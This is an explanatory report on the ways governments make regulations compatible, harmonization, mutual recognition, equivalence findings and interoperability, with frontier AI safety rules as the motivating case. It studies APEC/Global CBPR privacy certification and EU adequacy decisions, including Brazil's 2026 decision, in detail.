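# Interoperability and Harmonization as Ways to Align AI Safety Rules Across Rival Jurisdictions

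## What harmonization and interoperability mean

Harmonization and interoperability are two ways for governments to make separately written rules compatible. Governments harmonize rules by giving them the same or nearly the same content. With interoperability, they keep their different rules but let the evidence or certificates that a company produces under one set count under another. Regulators have tried both on traded goods and personal data, and now face the same choice over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the agents developers build on them.

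A developer can release a frontier model in dozens of countries at once, and each country can have its own safety rules. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes how far apart the United States, the EU and China stood by August 2026. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and it disclaimed any compulsory licensing. The EU had a binding law, the AI Act, but had just postponed the duties on high-risk systems by 16 months. China was building a separate international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it. A developer that serves all three markets therefore faces different expectations about what it must do and how it must prove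 that it has done it.

Such differences mean that companies must pay to find out what the rules are, adapt the product, and prove that it complies, according to the OECD's theoretical paper *Trade-Related International Regulatory Co-operation* (2016). For example, the paper lists different compression-test thresholds for toys for children under three. The threshold was 110 newtons in the EU and 114 in Australia and Japan. The United States used 89 newtons for the youngest children and 111.3 for those over 18 months, and Canada required no such test. A toy that withstands 114 newtons would seem to meet all these requirements, so its maker would hardly need to redesign it but might still have to pay several laboratories to prove that it complies. AI developers already face the cost of finding out what the rules are. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) report in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*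 that firms do not know which frameworks and standards to follow, or whom to hire to check their compliance.

Differences between countries' rules can also have benefits. The OECD paper expresses a country's net gain from a regulation as W = D − T. D is the domestic effect, which combines the harm the rule prevents with its effects on the country's own market, and T is the trade cost of differing from other countries' rules. Copying a neighbour's rule lowers T, but it can also lower D if that rule suits local conditions badly or sets a lower level of safety. A government can instead keep its own rule and accept the neighbour's as equivalent. This also lowers T, but it preserves D only if the two rules achieve the same thing, and most arguments about fitting safety rules together concern whether they do.

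### Standards, certificates and conformity assessment

Officials who negotiate over AI rules share a vocabulary that comes mostly from trade in goods. A jurisdiction is a territory whose government can make and enforce rules, such as the United States or, within it, California. The World Trade Organization's treaty on product rules, the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, defines a standard as a document from a recognised body that sets out voluntary rules or guidelines for repeated use. It calls the compulsory kind a technical regulation. Governments often turn standards into technical regulations, and the treaty requires them to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. The treaty excludes services, so it may well not cover a model that customers use over the internet, and for AI it is useful mainly for its definitions.

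Conformity assessment is any activity that shows that a product, process, system, person or body meets specified requirements. The definition in Electropedia, an online technical vocabulary, includes testing, inspection and certification, as well as accreditation, in which one body vouches for the competence of the testers. The resulting statement, such as a certificate, conveys assurance but gives no legal guarantee by itself, a caution that Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces from the international standard ISO/IEC 17000. A company that vouches for itself makes a declaration, while certification comes from an independent third party. Many AI safety promises are declarations. When a developer announces that it has followed its own safety framework, the published document that lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it will respond if it finds them, nobody outside the company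 has certified that claim.

### Four ways to fit rules together

The OECD's *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* defines harmonization as the "adoption of joint rules across two or more jurisdictions". Governments can draft a text together, refer to a standard from an international body, or adopt a rule that one of them already has. Joint rules can still diverge in practice. EU member states, for example, write each EU directive into their own law and enforce it themselves. The OECD warns that uneven enforcement can still impose large costs on companies. A uniform rule may also suit some governments badly, and it makes it harder for any of them to try a different approach.

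Mutual recognition is an agreement by which each jurisdiction accepts the other's approvals or tests for its own market. In the strong form, the parties accept each other's rules. This is rare outside the EU and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, apart from a few narrow deals such as the one between the EU and the United States on organic food. Usually, a body in the exporting country tests the product against the importing country's rules, and the importing country accepts the result. Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data, governments accept each other's safety tests of chemicals, and the OECD puts the benefit at more than €309 million a year. The OECD also finds that agreements of this kind are expensive to negotiate and maintain. Rivals start without the two conditions it finds these agreements need to deliver benefits, which are rules that already differ little and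 high trust in each other's regulators.

A jurisdiction can make an equivalence finding without any agreement, by deciding for itself that another's rules protect as well as its own. The WTO treaty requires members to give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign technical regulations as equivalent, if they judge that those regulations fulfil the objectives of their own. The UK government's *UK-India CETA Chapter 7*, part of a trade agreement, has almost the same clause. Both texts leave the decision to the importing side. A government can act quickly on this basis. In April 2020, during the pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration let health workers use disposable respirators that met other countries' requirements, even where the American institute that normally approves respirators had not approved them. The European Commission's equivalence findings for data protection are called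 adequacy decisions, and they let personal data flow freely to the country concerned.

Interoperability lets jurisdictions keep different rules but use evidence produced for one another's regulators. Governments can do this with a shared certificate, an agreed test method or a common reporting form. A more modest tool is the crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. Mutual recognition of test results is the most binding form of interoperability, because governments promise in advance to accept the evidence. Without that promise, a regulator may read a foreign test report, give it some weight and ask for more evidence.

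Three questions separate the four terms: what must be the same, who decides, and whose regulator enforces.

| | What must be the same | Who decides | Whose regulator enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonization | The content of the rules | Governments jointly, or one government that adopts another's rule | Each jurisdiction's own, applying matching rules |
| Mutual recognition | The reliability of tests and approvals; in the strong form, also the aims of the rules | Both governments, by agreement | Each jurisdiction's own in its market, while the partner supervises the testers on its territory |
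| Equivalence finding | The level of protection | The jurisdiction that makes the finding, alone | Mainly the other jurisdiction's; the one that made the finding can withdraw it |
| Interoperability | The form and quality of the evidence, or the list behind a certificate | Each jurisdiction, on what use it will make of the evidence | Each jurisdiction's own, applying its own rules |

Under equivalence findings and the strong form of mutual recognition, a government relies on foreign officials to protect its own people. A government making an equivalence finding therefore has to examine the people who apply the foreign law as well as its text. In adequacy decisions, for example, the European Commission examines whether the other country respects the rule of law and has an effective independent supervisory authority.

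### Where the labels mislead

The Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) are a voluntary privacy certification for companies. They began in 2011 in APEC, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, and the Global CBPR Forum now runs them. In a declaration published by the U.S. Department of Commerce, the governments that founded the Forum in 2022 said its purpose was "to promote interoperability". Yet every certified company meets one common list of requirements, which the members developed from nine privacy principles, according to the Global CBPR Forum's *Global CBPR Framework* (2023). Companies in Singapore and Canada therefore work through the same items, which looks a lot like harmonization.

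The contradiction disappears because the list applies only to companies that volunteer for it, and no member government has to write it into law. According to Yang's *The Emerging Model for Harmonizing Cross-Border Data Transfer Laws*, APEC's members recognised how hard it would be to agree on binding law of the European kind, so they designed the certification for organisations instead of states. A certified company still has to obey local data protection law wherever it operates. Member states therefore keep different rules while the certificate is valid in all of them, which makes the CBPR a case of interoperability. Every scheme of this kind still has a harmonized core, since a certifier needs a shared list to certify against. Yang reads the CBPR as a bottom-up approach through which this core may spread, with companies converging on common practice first and national laws possibly following.

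EU adequacy decisions raise the opposite difficulty. Yang counts them among the ways of harmonizing data protection law, while stressing that the EU makes them unilaterally. An adequacy decision produces no shared text. The Commission assesses the other country's law and practice and reaches its own conclusion, which the EU can also withdraw alone. The EU's Court of Justice struck down findings in favour of the United States in 2015 and 2020, and no joint body had a say in either ruling. Going by the answers in the table, adequacy is plainly an equivalence finding.

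An EU adequacy decision is an equivalence finding, but it can also lead a country to harmonize its law, so people who call it harmonization are partly right. A country that wants data to flow freely from Europe has a reason to bring its law closer to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Yang even says that the GDPR's level of protection governs other countries de facto. A government that rewrites its law to win an adequacy decision adopts another jurisdiction's rule, which is one of the routes to harmonization that the OECD lists.

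The word "interoperability" is less clear, because many official documents define it so broadly that it includes harmonization. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, writes that interoperability "does not mean identical rules everywhere, but mutual recognition and harmonization" that let AI systems operate across borders. Faveri and colleagues go further and treat harmonization, interoperability and similar terms as names for effectively the same concept, simplifying the governance landscape. Onikepe (2024), in *Interoperability in AI Governance*, found no global agreement on what the word means in AI governance. The loose usage extends to heads of government. In June 2026 the leaders of the G7 group of large advanced economies committed to move toward what Tanner and colleagues summarise as a "harmonized, interoperable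 framework" for child safety online.

In the wide sense, interoperability is a reasonable name for the goal of letting companies operate in several countries without meeting contradictory demands, and harmonization is one means to that goal. The OECD also uses the word this way, but it sorts the means into those that harmonize rules and those that keep rules different and connect them. The breadth probably suits diplomats, since a government can endorse interoperability without saying whether it will change its own law. But it makes choosing between policies harder, because a commitment to interoperability in the wide sense rules out almost nothing. The narrow sense is more useful here, with interoperability meaning a method that leaves rules different and harmonization meaning making them the same or nearly so.

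### Two poles, and why privacy is the test case

In these narrow senses, the two words mark the ends of a range. Certification that several governments accept, as in the CBPR, is near the interoperability end. It requires companies to adjust but can leave national law as it is. Alignment with one jurisdiction's standard as a condition of access to its market, as with EU adequacy, is near the harmonization end, since it is governments that adjust. Alignment works best for a jurisdiction whose market others cannot do without. The OECD observes that regulatory co-operation is easier between economies of different sizes, with an obvious rule-maker and rule-taker, than between equals.

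Real schemes mix harmonization and interoperability. The GDPR accepts both adequacy decisions and approved certification as bases for sending data abroad. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada recognises the CBPR as a valid way to transfer data, but it also requires each country to have a legal framework that protects personal information and encourages all three to draw on the same international principles. Private bodies also help connect schemes. *Mapping Updated Global CBPR and Global PRP Systems’ Program Requirements* (2026) maps the CBPR requirements to the GDPR, so a company can see how much of its certification work it can reuse in Europe. It was published by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, part of the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, which promotes the CBPR as part of the only "truly multilateral solution" for data flows. European regulators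 don't have to accept the mapping, and the centre disclaims all liability for anyone who acts on it.

Privacy is the natural test case because both models have operated there side by side for more than a decade. The EU was already issuing adequacy decisions when APEC's leaders endorsed the CBPR in 2011. According to Yang, in July 2024 nine economies took part in APEC's system and 15 countries and territories held an EU adequacy finding. The United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea were in both groups, so the same governments can be observed using both systems. Privacy also involves familiar rivals. The United States, the EU and China restrict or free data for different reasons, which Yang relates to their industries, their politics and their ideas of privacy and security. China is a member of APEC but was not among the nine economies in its system.

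## Certification under the Cross-Border Privacy Rules

A CBPR certificate depends on a government's commitment that the scheme's requirements are enforceable under its law, a certifier's commitment to check companies impartially, and a company's public commitment to comply. The Global CBPR Forum's *Policies, Rules and Guidelines* (2024) disclaim any binding international obligation. Breaking one of these commitments therefore has legal consequences only under a contract or a country's own law.

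### How a government joins

To join the Forum, a government must send a letter of intent and meet three conditions set out in the terms of reference (Global CBPR Forum, 2023). It must show that its legal system fits the Forum's privacy framework. It must have a privacy regulator in the Global Cooperation Arrangement for Privacy Enforcement (Global CAPE), through which regulators help one another with cross-border cases. Finally, it must either plan to use an accountability agent, the body that certifies companies, and explain how its law would enforce the requirements, or show that its law already accepts the certificates as a basis for sending personal data abroad. A committee reviews the application, and an assembly of all the members decides by consensus, so a single member can block an applicant.

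Governments that are not ready for full membership can become associates, which attend meetings but have no part in decisions. Associate status lasts two years. The Forum expects the government to apply for full membership in that time, but the government can ask for an extension. The United Kingdom became the first associate in 2023 and has since renewed its status.

Members of the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) system do not need a comprehensive privacy law. The *Global CBPR & Global PRP Systems Playbook* (2026), from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, explains how the United States qualifies without one. American consumer law forbids deceptive business practices, so the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that publicly promises to follow the CBPR and then does not. Most other members enforce the requirements through matching provisions in their data protection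 laws. This flexibility lets countries with very different legal systems join the same scheme, but it also makes the penalty for the same breach depend on where the company is certified.

If a government joins without an accountability agent, companies on its territory can send data to certified companies elsewhere, but companies headquartered there cannot be certified themselves. CIPL presents this option as an advantage for small jurisdictions, which avoid the expense of setting up a certifier.

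### How the Forum approves certifiers

An accountability agent can be a business, a non-profit organisation or a public body, including the privacy regulator. A member government nominates it, a committee of members checks it against common criteria, and the assembly decides by consensus. The first approval lasts one year and later ones last two. A government can withdraw its nomination on its own, which ends the agent's recognition in that jurisdiction. Companies lose the certificates an agent issued there if the agent loses recognition or the government leaves the Forum.

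In April 2024 the Global CBPR Forum listed eight approved agents in five jurisdictions. The United States had four, and Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan (participating as Chinese Taipei) had one each. Australia, Canada, Mexico and the Philippines were members without an agent. The Philippines' National Privacy Commission has invited organisations to apply for the role. A member can also ask to use an agent operating in another member's territory.

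Companies pay the agents that assess them, which creates a conflict of interest. The Global CBPR Forum's *Accountability Agent Recognition Application* sets rules to limit this. An agent must separate its certification staff from its sales and consulting staff, and it may not sell advice on privacy or data security to a company that it certifies. It can sell that company other kinds of consulting if it discloses the work and explains its safeguards. These rules deal with the worst conflicts, but an agent still loses fees when it turns applicants away, and an American company that expects a refusal can try another agent. The main outside check is that agents must publish complaint statistics and anonymised notes on some of the complaints they have resolved.

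### How a company earns and keeps a certificate

A company applies in the jurisdiction where it is "primarily located", which in practice means where it has its headquarters. It first assesses itself with a questionnaire based on the scheme's 50 requirements, which turn the nine privacy principles into concrete duties. Under the principle of notice, for example, a company must say in its privacy policy whether it may pass people's information to third parties. It must also protect data in proportion to its sensitivity, let people see and correct what it holds about them, and put someone in charge of compliance.

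The accountability agent then checks the answers. It may interview staff, inspect the company's data systems or scan its website, but the Forum's criteria make these steps optional, so a review can rest mostly on documents. The agent reports any shortcomings and verifies that the company has fixed them before certifying it. An agent can apply a stricter standard than the 50 requirements but not a looser one. The certified company must state publicly that it will comply, and American law makes that promise enforceable. The Forum adds the company to a public directory with the certificate's scope and expiry date, the agent's name and the regulator responsible.

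One certificate can cover any number of subsidiaries that follow the same privacy policies, or only a single line of business. The certificate is for controllers, the organisations that decide how to use personal data. Processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf, have a separate certification called Privacy Recognition for Processors (PRP), which covers only security and accountability. A controller that hires a certified processor is still responsible for what the processor does.

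Every year the company must attest that it still complies, and the agent must review it again before renewing the certificate. The agent must also review the company between renewals if the company makes a material change to its privacy policy or if the agent has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach.

### Where complaints go, and what a certificate leaves untouched

Someone who believes that a certified company has mishandled their data can complain to the company, its accountability agent, the regulator named in the directory or an address at the Forum. Under the Forum's rules, the company is expected to try to settle the complaint first, then the agent, and the regulator handles whatever remains unresolved. If the agent finds a breach, it sets a deadline for correcting it. The agent can suspend the company's right to show its seal, name the company publicly or fine it, and must end the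 certification if the company does not comply. It refers the case to a regulator when it reasonably believes that the uncorrected breach may also violate the law.

The regulator where a company is certified enforces its certificate, even when the complaint comes from another country. A certified Californian company's customer in Manila would depend on the Federal Trade Commission to enforce the company's CBPR promise, although Philippine law would still apply within its scope. The Philippine regulator could ask the Commission for help through Global CAPE, but the authority that receives such a request decides whether to help.

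A certified company must still obey domestic law, and to keep its certificate it must also meet any CBPR requirements that go beyond that law. The accountability agent verifies only compliance with the CBPR, so a certificate issued in Singapore does not show that the company complies with Singapore's own data protection law. Nor does a certificate make a data transfer lawful unless the exporting country's law accepts it for that purpose.

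### Uptake since 2011

The United States was the first economy to join, in 2012, a year after APEC's leaders endorsed the scheme. IBM was the first company certified, and growth was slow after that. Vasquez Callo-Müller (2018), in *GDPR and CBPR*, a brief for APEC's policy unit, called the shortage of accountability agents one of the scheme's main challenges. Later counts appear in Latch's *Industry Perspective* (2023), a paper for APEC's business advisers; the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Comparative analysis of core elements of GDPR certification* (2024); and the Global CBPR Forum's *Global Forum Assembly (GFA) Chair Annual Report* (2026).

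| Date | Governments and agents | Certified companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | 6 of 21 APEC economies, 2 agents | No count given | Vasquez Callo-Müller |
| March 2023 | 9 of 21 APEC economies, 5 of them with agents | Just over 60 | Latch |
| First half of 2024 | 9 members, 8 agents | Over 70 | G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities |
| June 2025 | 9 members, 4 associates | About 100, covering over 2,000 entities | Global CBPR Forum |
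| About March 2026 | 10 members, 4 associates | 30% more than in June 2025, or roughly 130 | Global CBPR Forum |

The number of certified companies has roughly doubled in three years but is still very small compared with the number that could apply. SGTech, the Singapore trade association that published Latch's paper, alone has over 1,000 member companies. The count of entities better reflects the scheme's reach, since many certificates belong to large corporate groups. Recent growth may also be overstated, because the 2023 and 2024 figures count CBPR certificates, while the June 2025 figure is for the launch of the CBPR and PRP certificates together, so some of the increase may come from processors.

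Fewer than half of APEC's economies had joined the Cross-Border Privacy Rules system by 2023. The Global CBPR Forum's *Annual Work Program* (2026) sets a goal of increasing the number of certified companies by 50% by April 2027 and encourages members without an agent to appoint one. The Forum calls these goals voluntary and non-binding. Its members and associates fund it through voluntary contributions.

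### Why so few companies applied

In 2022 the Singapore members of the APEC Business Advisory Council (ABAC), through which business leaders advise APEC's governments, investigated why so few companies had applied for certification. They surveyed companies in ABAC's and its partners' networks, consulted some of them individually and held a closed roundtable. Latch's paper reports the results, giving shares of respondents but not how many there were. Only slightly over half of the respondents had heard of the CBPR, although companies in such networks probably know more about APEC's schemes than most.

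Three-quarters of respondents had no difficulty moving personal data across borders. They mostly used contracts or binding corporate rules, which are privacy rules that a corporate group adopts for transfers among its own companies. A contract solves an immediate problem quickly, while certification takes longer and needs the support of senior management. Most of these companies therefore did not have the problem that the CBPR was meant to solve, or had already solved it another way. However, companies said that a privacy certificate gave them a good starting point in contract negotiations and lowered the cost. Some expected certificates to become better value as privacy rules grow more complicated.

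Demand from clients varied. One company said more of its clients were asking for the certificate, particularly in Japan and Singapore. Another considered applying but decided against it because it found almost no demand. A certificate is worth more when clients and governments recognise it, but they have little reason to ask for one that only about 60 companies hold. Companies at the roundtable said the certificate's value would rise as more economies joined.

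Latch reports that many smaller firms could not afford certification, and that those with limited time and money met domestic requirements first. One firm that helps others obtain certificates offered the CBPR in a package with the local privacy mark, but its smaller clients still put the local mark first. One large firm instead struggled to find an agent able to assess a business with many subcontractors and operations in several countries, and warned that certification and renewal could take such companies up to six months.

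Some companies worried that a certificate would expose them to more enforcement. An accountability agent can penalise a certified company and report it to a regulator, a risk that companies avoid by not applying. Certification also gives them no relief from domestic rules. Latch therefore recommends that governments count certification as evidence of compliance with parts of their own laws, so that companies do not pay twice to prove the same thing. Latch also suggests grants and group certificates for small firms and urges governments to support the scheme more publicly.

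### From APEC to a global forum

APEC could admit only its own 21 economies to the scheme, but governments outside the region were interested. When the participating economies founded the Global CBPR Forum in 2022, they therefore opened it to any jurisdiction that meets its conditions. The Forum adopted APEC's requirements unchanged, approved its first accountability agents in 2024 and began running its own certifications in June 2025. Later that year, Fintech News reported, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a financial district with its own data protection commissioner, became the first member from outside APEC. The Forum's *Members & Associates* page lists Bermuda, Mauritius, Nigeria and the United Kingdom as associates.

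The Forum has also gained some of the legal recognition that companies told Latch they wanted. Its annual report lists Japan, Singapore, the DIFC and Bermuda as jurisdictions that accept CBPR certification as a legal basis for sending data abroad. Companies there can send personal data to a certified recipient in another country without relying on a separate contract for the purpose. Japan wrote the CBPR into its legislation. According to a DIFC press release (2024), the DIFC's commissioner recognised the scheme in 2022, before the district joined the Forum. Singapore also accepts the certificate for processors.

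In total, three of the ten members and one associate give the certificate this recognition. The report lists no such recognition for the other seven members, where the certificate is mostly useful for a company's reputation and for showing clients that it takes care of data. These seven governments have committed to enforcing the requirements but give companies no legal benefit for meeting them.

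In March 2026 the Global CBPR Forum raised the number of requirements from 50 to 57 and revised three existing ones. According to the Forum's *Updates to the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules System Strengthen Global Interoperability*, companies will have to take more responsibility for sensitive data and children's data, assess and reduce risks, and have a process for telling people when a breach affects them. They must let people refuse direct marketing and withdraw consent to the use of data that the company no longer needs. They must also keep records of how they process data, and the person in charge of compliance must have suitable qualifications. The new requirements apply from 1 April 2027, and companies that already hold a certificate move to them when they next renew.

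The update creates a new difficulty because APEC's original system still exists. In the ABAC consultations, companies had asked for the two systems to stay aligned to avoid facing another set of rules. Until April 2027 the requirements are identical and companies can take part in both systems. After that, the requirements will differ unless APEC makes the same changes.

### Whether the standard is strong enough

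Legal scholars criticised the CBPR's foundations before the first company was certified. In *Inadequate*, Hargreaves examined the APEC Privacy Framework, whose nine principles became the basis of the certification. Hargreaves argued that European law treats control over one's own data as a right, while APEC treated it as a way to raise consumer confidence and growth, to be traded off against costs to business. Hargreaves thought this approach led to weak protection, with many exemptions and no strong means of enforcement, and concluded that the European Commission should not find a country's law adequate if it simply copied the framework.

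The certification scheme partly addresses the complaint about enforcement, since it added agents who can penalise companies, backed by regulators. It does less to address the complaint about purpose. The Forum's 2023 framework still aims to reconcile privacy with "business and societal needs and commercial interests", and calls for "consistent rather than identical approaches" among its members.

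Supporters reply that the CBPR sets only a minimum. Vasquez Callo-Müller calls it misleading to say that the scheme falls below stricter national laws, because governments remain free to demand more. This is a good answer to the fear that the CBPR will weaken domestic law. It is less convincing where a strict country accepts the certificate as a legal basis for sending data abroad. If the recipient is in a country with weaker laws, the CBPR requirements may be most of the protection the data still has.

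The best available test of that strength is the G7 privacy authorities' 2024 comparison of the conditions for certification under the GDPR and the CBPR. The authorities included regulators from both camps, since Japan, Canada and the United States belong to the Forum while France, Germany and Italy apply the GDPR. They found that both systems include principles such as transparency, security and limits on how companies use data, and require companies to handle complaints. The table shows the main differences, with the Forum's 2026 changes added.

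| | GDPR certification for transfers | CBPR certification |
|---|---|---|
| Court action by individuals | People can sue the recipient in a European court and claim compensation | Depends on the law of each member |
| Supervision | The recipient must accept audits and decisions by a European regulator | The regulator where the company is certified |
| Laws in the recipient's country | The parties must check that these do not defeat the safeguards, and stop the transfer if they do | No equivalent |
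| Government demands for data | The recipient must tell the sender, challenge unlawful demands and disclose as little as possible | The company must have a procedure, but the scheme does not say what it should contain |
| Storage | No longer than the purpose of the transfer requires | No set limit |
| Data breaches | The recipient must tell the regulator and, where the risk is high, the people affected | From April 2027, the company must have a process for telling the people affected |
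| Decisions made by automated means alone | Only under certain conditions, with a right to human intervention | No equivalent |

More requirements for companies could close some of these gaps, and the 2026 update has already narrowed the one on breaches. The gaps on court action, foreign laws and government demands are harder to close because they depend on what states do. A company can promise to resist an unlawful demand for data, but it cannot promise that its government will make none or that its country's courts will hear a foreign customer's claim. The GDPR therefore requires companies to stop a transfer when the destination country's law defeats the safeguards. The CBPR has no such rule, and its members probably could not have agreed on one, because it would require companies to judge other members' laws.

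The stricter standard also had the drawback that it was not yet in use. When the G7 authorities made their comparison in the first half of 2024, six years after the GDPR took effect, the EU had not approved any certification scheme for transfers. The CBPR had over 70 certified companies at the time, so it was already protecting some data in practice.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership has offered the most detailed defence of the updated standard. Its 2026 mapping finds that 72% of the new CBPR requirements fully align with the GDPR and that the rest are similar to something in it. The centre receives funding from its law firm and more than 85 member companies, but the larger problem is that the mapping doesn't measure how much of the GDPR the CBPR lacks. It tests only whether a European regulator could use the GDPR to enforce each CBPR requirement, so a scheme with a single requirement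 copied from the GDPR would score 100%.

The centre also made the comparison in the other direction and found that the CBPR does not cover the right to move one's data to another service, automated decisions, privacy by design and by default, or the GDPR's rules on passing data onward to further recipients. The centre regards these gaps as matters to discuss and encourages the EU to open talks with the Forum. Experts from the EU and APEC had already published a non-binding crosswalk between the CBPR and Europe's binding corporate rules in 2014, and in August 2017 APEC's privacy group met the European Commission to discuss recognising the CBPR as a certification under the GDPR.

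## Adequacy decisions in EU data protection law

Companies join the CBPR one at a time, but an EU adequacy decision usually covers a whole country, so companies there do not have to apply or pay a certifier. The European Commission has to examine much more than a CBPR accountability agent does, because it is vouching for the country's courts, regulators and intelligence agencies as well as its rules for companies.

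### The test of essential equivalence

EU law has required an "adequate" level of protection in the receiving country since 1995. In 2015 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that this meant protection "essentially equivalent" to that inside the EU. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/179* (2026), which approved Brazil, explains how the test works. A country can use different methods from the GDPR's if they are effective in practice, and the European Commission judges the system as a whole rather than article by article.

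To receive an adequacy decision, a country must have rules for companies that protect people about as well as the GDPR does, and an independent regulator able to enforce them. Europeans whose data goes there must be able to obtain a remedy, including against the government, from a court or another independent body that can issue binding orders. Police and intelligence agencies may interfere with people's privacy only as far as is strictly necessary for a legitimate purpose.

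The limits on surveillance are probably the hardest to meet. A parliament can pass a privacy law for companies modeled closely on the GDPR, but few governments want to change how their intelligence agencies work at a foreign authority's request. These limits are also the biggest difference between adequacy and certification.

### The procedure, with Brazil as the example

The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* lists four steps in the formal procedure. The Commission proposes a decision, the European Data Protection Board gives an opinion, representatives of the member states approve the proposal, and the Commission adopts it. Before proposing a decision, the Commission studies the country's law and talks to its government, which can take years. Duball's *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement* (2026) reports that the EU's justice commissioner acknowledged negotiations with Brazil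 in 2023. The formal procedure opened on 5 September 2025.

Brazil had passed a general data protection law in 2018, created a regulator, the ANPD, in 2019, and made it independent in 2022. The Commission found the law similar to the GDPR in its structure and main parts, including its definition of personal data and its reach over foreign companies that serve people in Brazil.

The Brazilian law applies only partly to national security, so the Commission also relied on other checks on the intelligence agencies. A joint committee of Congress can audit their ongoing operations and investigate citizens' complaints. The ANPD can also audit the agencies. Anyone, including a foreigner living abroad, can sue without first proving that an agency collected their data, which matters because people rarely know when an agency is watching them. Brazil also accepts the rulings of the Inter-American Court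 of Human Rights.

These safeguards exist in law, but the Commission had less evidence of how well they work. For example, it describes the congressional committee's powers more than the committee's record of using them.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted its opinion on Brazil on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commission implementing decision on the adequate level of protection of personal data* (2026). The Board welcomed how closely Brazilian law followed European law but asked for clarification on several points, including the assessments companies must make of risky uses of data. The Commission does not have to follow the Board's opinion, but its final decision listed these assessments first among matters to watch, so the Board probably had some influence.

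A committee of member state representatives then endorsed the draft. The European Parliament has no vote on adequacy. The Parliament and the Council, which represents member state governments, can ask the Commission to maintain, amend or withdraw a decision, but only on the grounds that the Commission exceeded its powers.

The Commission adopted its adequacy decision for Brazil on 26 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. The formal stage had taken less than five months, but more than seven years had passed since Brazil enacted its data protection law. Adequacy decisions bind every member state and its regulators, but a national regulator that doubts one must be able to take its objections to a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice to rule.

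Brazil's ANPD made a matching decision, recognising the EU's protection as adequate under Brazilian law. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the resolution was published on 27 January. Officials call the result "mutual adequacy", but it consists of two separate equivalence findings. Together they let data flow freely for business, administration and research among about 670 million people (Kanstinger, 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*). The EU's finding excludes transfers made only for public security or law enforcement, and a separate agreement with Europol, the EU's police agency, governs those.

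The Commission must monitor Brazil continuously and review the adequacy decision at least every four years. The ANPD helps with the review, and members of the Board are invited to take part. If protection weakens, the Commission sets Brazil a deadline to correct the problem. It can then suspend, repeal or narrow the decision, and in urgent cases it can act immediately.

Reviews have often come late. The Commission did not publish its first review of the eleven decisions made under the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR until January 2024, when Argentina's decision was over twenty years old. The first review of South Korea came in July 2026, more than four and a half years after that country's decision. So far only the Court of Justice, not the Commission, has ended a decision because a country's protection fell short.

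### Who holds a decision

The Commission's press release on Brazil, *The EU and Brazil conclude agreements*, lists 16 earlier recipients of adequacy decisions, so Brazil is the seventeenth. Twelve of the 17 are UN members, four are self-governing territories and one is an international organisation. The table gives the scope of each decision.

| Recipient | Adopted | What the decision covers |
|---|---|---|
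| Andorra, Argentina, Faroe Islands, Guernsey, Isle of Man, Israel, Jersey, New Zealand, Switzerland, Uruguay | Under the 1995 directive | Generally, data that the recipient's own data protection law covers |
| Canada | Under the 1995 directive | Commercial organisations under the federal privacy law |
| Japan | 2019 | Companies, with supplementary rules for data from the EU |
| South Korea | 2021 | Most organisations, with additional rules |
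| United Kingdom | 2021, renewed 2025 | Broad coverage, with a separate decision for law enforcement |
| United States | 2023 | Only companies that join the Data Privacy Framework |
| European Patent Organisation | 2025 | The organisation itself |
| Brazil | 2026 | Organisations subject to Brazil's data protection law |

The Canadian and American decisions cover only some recipients. A Canadian public body, for example, cannot rely on the Canadian decision to receive data from Europe. Japan's regulator wrote supplementary rules that bind companies handling data from the EU. These rules treat more kinds of data as sensitive and restrict when a company may pass the data on to another country.

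About 160 members of the United Nations are outside the EU and the three other countries that apply the GDPR. After a quarter of a century, only about 7% of these eligible countries hold an adequacy decision. The CBPR's ten members are not directly comparable, because a government's membership does not cover a company until that company applies.

Adequacy decisions also link each country only to the EU. Japan and Brazil both hold one, but this gives a Japanese company no right to send data to Brazil. A CBPR certificate, by contrast, is valid in all member jurisdictions, although few of them give it legal effect. In March 2024 the Commission brought together ministers and regulators from the 15 countries and territories that then held adequacy decisions. They discussed closer cooperation on enforcement, but the decisions remain separate.

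### How seeking adequacy changed foreign law

More countries have laws that resemble the GDPR than hold an adequacy decision, and resemblance alone does not show that a country passed its law to gain adequacy. Governments have other reasons to copy the GDPR. It gives them a complete text to adapt, and it already applies to many foreign companies that serve people in Europe, so a similar law at home may cost those companies little. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 has much in common with the GDPR, but China has no adequacy decision, and its government's access to data makes one very unlikely.

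Better evidence comes from cases where a government changed something specific that stood in the way of a decision. Japan's supplementary rules are the clearest example, because they apply only to data from the EU and would have had no purpose without an adequacy decision. Such changes can be narrow, and Japan's rules gave no extra protection to Japanese people's own data. South Korea made a broader change. Its lack of a sufficiently independent regulator had held up talks with the European Commission, and a 2020 reform gave its data protection commission independence and stronger powers.

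The evidence that Brazil changed its data protection rules to qualify for an adequacy decision is mixed. The government wrote its 2018 law before any public sign of adequacy talks, so other motives may explain most of it. The regulator's independence, gained in 2022, fits better with an effort to qualify. Brazil upgraded the regulator's status again on 17 September 2025, twelve days after the Commission opened the formal procedure. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the Commission's assessment was the reason.

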